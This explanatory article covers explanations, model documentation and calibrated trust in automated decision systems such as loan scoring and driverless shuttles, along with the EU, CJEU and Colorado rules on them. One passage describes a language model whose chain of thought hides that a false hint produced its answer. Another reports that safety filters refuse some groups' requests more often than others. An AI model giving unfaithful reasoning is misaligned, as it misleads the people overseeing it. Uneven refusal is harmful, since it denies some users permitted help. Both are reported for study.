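# Explanations, documentation and trust in autonomous decision systems

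## What explanation, documentation and calibrated trust mean

Autonomous decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or situations, or recommend them to a human who makes the final decision. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and carmakers to steer and brake. Most newer systems learn their rules from past data, and the resulting system is often so complicated that even its developers cannot tell why it made a particular decision. Legislators and standards bodies increasingly ask developers to explain individual decisions and to keep written records of whole systems. Both demands rest partly on the hope that people who understand a system will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Explanations might instead just make people trust the system more, whether or not it is right, and distinguishing these effects requires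 careful definitions.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes a model letter for lenders that refuse a loan after automated scoring. In this letter, *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), the lender writes that a scoring system gave points to each item in the application, based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers, and that the total was too low. The lender then gives four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report. This list is an explanation, meaning information that comes with a system's decision and should show why the system reached it. The applicant can use it to find and dispute an error, such as a recorded inquiry that never took place. But the letter includes no information about how often the scoring system is wrong.

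Documentation is a written record of the whole system, covering its purpose, data, tests, limits and changes. Here it might record that the developer built the system for small personal loans, that the repayment histories include few self-employed people, and that nobody has checked the system on mortgages. The record isn't about this applicant in particular, but a self-employed applicant who read it would have reason to ask for a review of the decision.

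A test of accuracy compares the system's predictions with what happened. For example, a tester might have the system score 1,000 past loans and find that 300 fall below the approval line, but that 120 of those borrowers repaid, so 40% of the refusals would have been mistakes. The test measures how often the system is wrong but doesn't explain its decisions. It also leaves out applicants the lender refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid.

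A system that does well on one of these won't necessarily do well on the others. The four reasons may describe the calculation exactly even if it predicts badly, and a system with an excellent record may come with reasons that have little to do with how it works.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. A lender's points table with a dozen rows would qualify if the lender showed it to the applicant. A more complicated model that its builders did not design for people to read needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the fact.

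Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For example, income might lower an applicant's score by 30 points and occupation by 12, while a long stay at one address raises it by 8. For a photograph, the attribution can be shown as a heat map of the parts that counted most. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan on £45,000. They define a counterfactual as a change to some inputs, with all others held fixed, that produces a different score. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

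Many counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, and the one with the smallest change is not always the most useful, because it may involve something the applicant cannot change, such as age. A higher salary may also require a new job, which alters other inputs, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals and combining changes where that is more realistic. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change to get a different result. They argue that explanations can do this without revealing the model's internal logic.

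A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and it reads like a record of how the model reached that answer. It is such a record only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives what really caused the output. An explanation that only sounds convincing is merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case if the explanation is not faithful.

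*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives a more detailed definition with four conditions. Each written step must matter to the answer, so that replacing the step with its negation would change the result. The answer must depend only on the steps, no critical cause may be missing, and the steps must follow the standards of correct reasoning. In the paper's example, a question about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may write out the geometry properly, then copy 32 into the last line without mentioning the hint that produced the answer.

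Barez and colleagues call the fourth condition "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but they also count it among conditions that are jointly necessary. It seems better to leave it out, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include its flaws.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They call for grading methods by how faithful they are, with evidence about the models and inputs on which each method is faithful enough to use.

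They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and perform better, although every explanation they saw was false. So better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation was faithful. A faithful explanation also may not improve decisions, since a layperson may learn nothing useful from an accurate account of a calculation in an unfamiliar field.

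### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary of trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they trust little. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students choosing between human experts and AI, found that students had low trust in AI but relied on it heavily. One student called it terrible at maths, and another pointed out that nothing else was available at two in the morning.

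Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See give examples of both, which they call misuse and disuse, the older terms. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit of automation.

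Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add the notion of specificity because matching the system's average performance is not enough. Suppose a scoring system is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of the self-employed, and two thirds of applicants are salaried. It is right 80% of the time overall. A loan officer who expects 80% accuracy in every case is correct about the average but trusts the system too little with salaried applicants and far too much with the self-employed. For decisions, calibrated trust needs to match the system's reliability for each kind of case.

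Lee and See group the information that people base trust on into three kinds: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond fairly well to the test, the explanation and the document in the loan case. Lee and See also note that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with only one.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, unlike trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines a model as trustworthy with respect to a stated task or promise if the model is capable of keeping to it. Trust is warranted when that capability causes it. The paper's counterexample is trust based on a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good models and good interfaces, so this trust is often correct, but it would not change if someone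 damaged the model and left the interface alone.

Researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. A level of trust can also be correct by luck, so *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) treats appropriate trust and warranted trust as separate ideas.

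Jacovi and Miller also point out that an explanation can make a model more useful without making it more accurate. Suppose a model is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one kind of applicant and usually wrong about another, a user can tell which outputs to believe and use the model well, even though its accuracy has not changed.

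### A hundred decisions

A hypothetical example shows the difference in numbers. A system chooses between two answers, such as "will repay" and "will default", in each of 100 cases, and is right in 80. A user accepts or rejects each output. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the right one.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Final answers correct |
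|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 70 | 12 | 82 | 78 |
| Explanations only raise trust | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Explanations help users tell right from wrong | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90 |

In the second row, acceptance rises from 82 to 94, but users get no more answers right, because they gain six by accepting more right outputs and lose six by accepting more wrong ones. A developer who measured only acceptance would report a success. In the third row, acceptance is the same as it was without explanations, and users get twelve more answers right. Someone who accepted every output without looking would score 80, which is higher than the score in either of the first two rows.

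If a user accepts R right outputs and W of the 20 wrong ones, total acceptance is R + W, while the number of correct final answers is R + (20 − W). Accepting more wrong outputs therefore raises acceptance but lowers accuracy, so a rise in acceptance, or in the trust behind it, does not by itself show whether that trust is well calibrated.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of the same idea, taken from signal detection theory. It separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. That ability is measured by d′, which is z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted), where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. For the three rows, d′ is about 0.90, 0.36 and 2.17. The users in the second row have therefore become worse at telling right outputs from wrong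 ones. They accept 90% of the wrong outputs, up from 60%, and their final score holds up only because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones.

Real users can also rely on AI too little. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but they often rejected advice that was correct. Across 16 further conditions in which people also received explanations, neither this ability nor the underreliance changed in any clear overall pattern.

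Counting acceptances can overstate a system's influence, because a user who accepts a correct output may already have had the same answer in mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 dealt with this by having people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the studies used such measures, and another ten relied on plain counts like those in the table.

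Questionnaires measure calibrated trust even less directly. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because a person can give high marks to a system that agrees with them. Respondents may also fail to separate trust from related concepts. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions and could hardly distinguish how much they trusted a prediction from how trustworthy or accurate they thought it was.

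### Four views of what should carry the weight

Some hold that trust without understanding is arbitrary. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it. Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation also gives people grounds to contest a decision.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be left only to interpretable models, whose explanations do not have to be reconstructed afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other.

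A third group cares more about testing than explaining. In Jacovi and Miller's analogy, patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, even though they don't follow the doctor's reasoning.

Some would rely on documents and outside audits, since few applicants or patients can judge a test or an explanation for themselves. Jacovi and Miller accept that an expert's verdict can give non-experts warranted trust in a system, though the non-experts then have to decide which experts to believe.

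## The documents developers are asked to write

Most of the documents that developers now write about AI systems are based on proposals researchers made in 2017 and 2018, usually by copying a practice from an older industry. The proposals were voluntary, but some of these documents are now a way to meet legal duties, and the largest AI companies publish others when they release a new model.

### Datasheets

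Capacitor manufacturers supply a datasheet with their products, covering operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train and test models. The aim was to stop people from using a dataset for a purpose it doesn't suit. One example in the paper was a set of three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs of faces. They were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.

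The creators of a dataset write its datasheet, mainly for developers who are thinking of using it. They explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and for the same reason don't want software to fill in the answers. Product teams at two technology companies who tried the questions tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections.

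Datasheets are still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require one for every training dataset they add to their registers. It also suggests recording decisions that later users could not easily reconstruct, such as how the creators filled in missing values. But language models can now do some of the writing. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2,541 cases to test how well language models draft documentation for models and datasets from research papers. They found a trade-off between filling in every field and keeping to what the sources support. If software does the writing, dataset creators need not do the thinking that Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would prompt.

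### Model cards, FactSheets and system cards

A datasheet doesn't show how well a model trained on the data performs. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) noted that systematic errors had come to light only after models in use had failed someone. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face.

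Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card of one or two pages with each model. Its nine sections cover basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as lighting or a person's age), the choice of metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers should give results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women and hired Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories.

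Model cards are intended for developers, corporate buyers, policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions. Those affected may benefit least. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better.

Model cards are now common on Hugging Face, a site where developers share more than two million models. But Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* that many developers leave sections blank.

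A product often contains several models. A speech translation service may combine a speech recogniser, a translator and a voice synthesiser, and components that are safe separately can form an unsafe system. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a document for the whole service. The supplier would write it for the developers who buy the service, who often lack the expertise to judge it. The document was based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard and reports its own tests. Suppliers could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and would have to issue a new version whenever the service changed. Adoption has been uneven, partly because FactSheets take more work to write and maintain than model cards.

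System cards also cover whole products, mostly those built on large language models. A chat assistant combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and rules about which requests to refuse, and these additions can change how it treats people. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that safety filters refuse some groups' requests more often than others', which a test of the model alone would miss. Developers use system cards to describe such risks and what they did about them, largely in prose. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and the reference list of *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) includes system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google and xAI call their documents for Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 model cards, so readers cannot rely on the name to tell what a document covers.

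### Cards for legal compliance

Several newer formats are meant for compliance officers or for software. The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) links each group of fields to the articles of the EU AI Act that it helps to satisfy, but the card covers only the model, not the system around it. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the whole life of a system, from design to monitoring after launch. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and maps those rules to the Act and to two management standards.

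Software can also check a card against the law. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool in which a developer fills in an extended model card and a language model compares it with five sets of rules, including the EU AI Act. Twelve practitioners took 28 minutes on average to complete the card. The comparison took less than two minutes and cost about $3. The tool's ratings of possible violations correlated with experts' ratings at 0.63, which seems good enough for a first screening but not for a final legal judgement. The tool checks only the developer's description, so a false description could pass.

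### A model card for a loan model

Suppose a lender's data team writes the following card for a hypothetical model that scores loan applications.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3.2, January 2026 |
| Intended use | Personal loans of £1,000 to £10,000; a loan officer reviews every refusal |
| Excluded uses | Mortgages, business loans, setting interest rates |
| Factors | Type of employment; no data on ethnicity |
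| Metrics | Three measures of error, with refusal below 600 points |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 loans from 2022 and 2023, none of them used in training |
| Training data | 90,000 loans from 2017 to 2021, 4% of them to self-employed people |
| Ethical considerations | A mistaken refusal may push someone towards more expensive credit |
| Known failures and caveats | The model treats a gap in salary payments as lost income, so people returning from parental leave score too low; no test on applicants whom the lender refused |

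The results section shows what would have happened if the model had decided on the 10,000 past loans.

| Group | Loans | Correct predictions | Refusals that were mistakes | Reliable borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 50% (550 of 1,100) | 6% (550 of 9,000) |
| Salaried | 8,000 | 91% | 45% (360 of 800) | 5% (360 of 7,200) |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 76% | 68% (170 of 250) | 20% (170 of 850) |
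| Retired | 1,000 | 96% | 40% (20 of 50) | 2% (20 of 950) |

The model's 90% accuracy is no better than a lender would have achieved by approving everyone, since 9,000 of the 10,000 borrowers repaid. The model may still be worth using, because it catches 550 of the 1,000 defaults and a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer. For self-employed people, the model was right 76% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 85% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing several error rates because the people who run a system and the people it judges often care about different mistakes.

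Suppose the lender refuses a self-employed electrician who asked for £6,000. From the card she can conclude that the lender used the model for its intended purpose, that a loan officer should have reviewed the refusal, and that the model is much less reliable for people like her. She has good reason to ask for a second look, because 68% of the self-employed borrowers the model would have refused in the test repaid their loans.

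Her chance of repaying may not be 68%. Everyone in the test had already received a loan, so the group was probably safer than the average applicant, and her finances may be better or worse than theirs. She also can't tell from the card which entries lowered her score, whether one of them was wrong, or what she could change. If she had recently returned from parental leave, she might suspect that the known fault had affected her, but she couldn't confirm it. The reasons in a refusal letter could help with some of this.

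The loan officer could get more out of the card, because its second table gives the separate figures that Lee and See's specific trust depends on. An officer who took those figures seriously would check refusals of self-employed applicants with particular care. It is unclear whether real officers would do so, and Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how readers interpret and use cards to future research.

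### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it for whoever must decide whether to allow that use. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts safety cases with a single performance threshold. A vehicle could pass any fixed test and still fail in a situation the test's designers had not thought of.

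In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules centre on a safety case and a safety management system, and manufacturers must show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

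Suppose a manufacturer wants to run an eight-seat shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. It starts with a top claim, which has to name the use: on this 4 km route, at up to 25 km/h, the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or anyone else on the road. It then divides this claim into sub-claims that should together establish it. For each sub-claim, it gives evidence and states what has to be true for the evidence to count.

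| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops in time for people in its path | Track tests in which it detected a child-sized dummy from at least 20 m away | There is no ice on the road |
| After a fault, it comes to a safe stop | Tests in which engineers disabled each sensor and computer in turn | Two parts do not fail at once |
| It copes with rare situations | 500,000 simulated trips, with ambulances, fallen branches and cyclists on the wrong side | The simulator resembles the real route |
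| It copes with ordinary traffic | 60,000 km on the route with a safety driver and no injuries | Traffic stays much the same |
| The operator will find and fix new problems | An audit of its safety management | Staff report near misses |

An assessor can then check whether each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers 6.9 m per second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels 3.5 m before it brakes. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so at 4 m/s² it needs another 6 m. The total of 9.5 m is well under the 20 m distance at which it detects the dummy. On ice, deceleration might fall to 1 m/s², and the stopping distance would rise to almost 28 m. The first sub-claim therefore fails on ice, and the manufacturer needs a rule for suspending the service in freezing weather.

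The road trial is limited evidence of safety, because zero injuries in 60,000 km shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one injury every 20,000 km. A human driver who injured someone that often would be very bad. Much of the argument therefore depends on the simulations and on the assumption that the simulator resembles the route. An amendment proposed in June 2026, which appears in *ADS* (2026) on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

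The UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting on performance after approval. The safety case isn't complete at approval, because evidence from the road may show that one of its assumptions was wrong.

### Event recorders

A machine can also produce records while it works. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They also argued that the public is unlikely to trust robots that lack one.

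*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, all with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, as are those for sensors and motors, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any reasons. Any reason it did store would itself be an explanation, and might not be faithful.

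*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case that shows how much investigators could learn from such data. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The recorder data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The data contain no entry for the fall. The investigators learn from interviews that Rose had climbed on a chair and had forgotten her alarm bracelet, and that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and recommend that it report lost connections to an engineer instead of to Rose.

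The UN rules make data recorders compulsory in driverless vehicles, and a May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs specifies images covering the seven seconds before and after an event. Developers are building similar recorders for AI agents. The one in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) can show whether anyone has changed, deleted or reordered an entry, but its designers do not promise that it captures every action.

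### Arguments for and against documentation

The main argument for documentation is that it covers a whole system. Every applicant's refusal letter, including the electrician's, could be accurate in every detail without anyone noticing that the model refuses a fifth of reliable self-employed borrowers. Other people can also check documentation. If a developer names a public test dataset, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test.

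Critics object that developers write these documents about their own products. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and Arnold and colleagues warn that suppliers may choose test conditions that make their products look good. Even an honest developer could report different results depending on the test. Vladimirova and colleagues tested one language model for stereotypes about four groups, defined by gender and religion. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for every group when they asked the model to continue a story, but in less than 5% for every group when they asked for a human-resources memo.

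Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish their test choices along with the results. Arnold and colleagues propose a common standard for metrics and test conditions, and they expect outside certification for the highest-stakes uses, as already happens with children's toys. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's log to a logbook that a crew writes itself. It proposes a hardware component, not built by the operator, to confirm which platform produced the log. These measures make a misleading document easier to expose if somebody has the access and motive to check it.

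Documents also go out of date. In an example from *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a model card still gives the rate of invented answers as 3% after the real rate has climbed to 9%. A card can also understate performance after an update. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for the first would have understated the fifth's performance. Arnold and colleagues' rule of a new document for every version solves the problem of updates, but it takes staff time. It doesn't help when the model stays the same and its users or their circumstances change, so developers also need to keep measuring performance after launch and compare it with the published figures.

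The objection that documentation leaves out individual decisions is harder to answer. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) points out that a model card may describe a system's general limitations but does not represent its reasoning in a particular case. A longer card would not fix this. To challenge her refusal properly, the electrician would need the lender's record of her application, including the data it entered and the version of the model that scored her.

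## What laws and courts require

The electrician's chance of seeing the lender's record of her application depends largely on where she lives. Some laws give people a right to learn why a system decided against them. Others require developers to document the whole system, usually for regulators or the businesses that buy it, and the electrician may never see those documents. A lender can fully meet one kind of duty while breaching the other.

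### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, dates from 2024. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives unexplained decisions as one reason for the law. If nobody can find out why a system rejected someone for a job, it is hard to tell whether the rejection was unfair. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and CV sorting. Others are safety-related AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

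Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe at least the system's purpose and general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how people can oversee the system, and how accurate it is for the groups it is meant for. Someone responsible must date and sign the test reports. The annex also mentions datasheets for training data, which Gebru and colleagues proposed as a voluntary format. Officials and outside assessors use the documentation to judge whether the system complies with the Act, but the provider doesn't have to show it to applicants.

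Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. The article lists what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A credit-scoring provider can decide much of what to record. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

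Under Article 13, staff at the deployer, here the lender, must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so it isn't clear that a provider has to build such features. Article 14 requires that people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring calibrated trust, but it doesn't oblige anyone to measure whether staff follow right outputs more often than wrong ones.

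Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A program that reads hospital scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than an Annex III use, so a patient would have no right to an explanation under this article.

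### When the EU duties start

The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 legislators postponed part of it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 11 to 13, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The date on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the Omnibus, is therefore still correct.

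| Duty | Who receives the information | Start for credit scoring | Start for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Authorities and outside assessors | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Logs (Article 12) | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
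| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Affected person | 2 August 2026 | None under this article |

For now, an applicant may have a right to an explanation from a lender whose supplier does not yet have to document the system. But the right may not apply yet either, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and legislators postponed Article 6, the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators could easily have delayed the right if they had wanted to.

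Older systems are a bigger problem for applicants. Under Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus, only the Act's bans on certain practices apply to high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a lender could keep using a scoring model from 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

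### A phone contract for €10 a month

European applicants also have an older right under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

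A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

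Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligations. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

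The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value that the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored her.

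The Vienna judges had a particular reason to want a check, because Dun & Bradstreet did not seem to have explained the calculation that led to CK being refused the contract. The information she received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. Even if the process is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the court ruled out sending her only a formula or a detailed account of every step.

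They suggested, as one example, that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. CK might learn, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether the company had her moving date right and argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse someone a phone.

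The judges also dealt with the two conflicting results. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the real result. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the decision really rested on the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or answer this question separately. It is therefore unclear how CK could find out whether the company had respected her right to a true explanation.

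The company lost its main argument on trade secrets. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that a member state cannot settle the matter in advance. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Vienna court still had to work out what CK should receive.

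The judgment covers only fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the same court held that a score itself counts as such a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer actually makes the decision and the score is only one consideration, the applicant has to rely on Article 86, which applies only where no other EU law gives the same right.

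BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the court's reasoning should also apply to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and have similar purposes. It also wants guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and explanations that let consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as poor data or missing human oversight. Applying the court's reasoning to Article 86 seems reasonable. The demand that explanations reveal breaches is harder to fit to the text, since Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Evidence about data quality belongs in the technical documentation, which goes to the authorities.

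### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before most of its duties took effect. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and education.

The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators dropped this duty, along with risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk (2026), adds that they also dropped detailed disclosures to consumers. Those disclosures would have included the principal reasons for a decision when a deployer refused someone.

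Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender that refuses a loan with the help of an automated system to send the applicant, within 30 days of the decision, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The lender might write that it refused the loan after a scoring system rated the application and a loan officer considered the rating. That appears to satisfy the bill's wording, although it doesn't tell the applicant why the rating was low.

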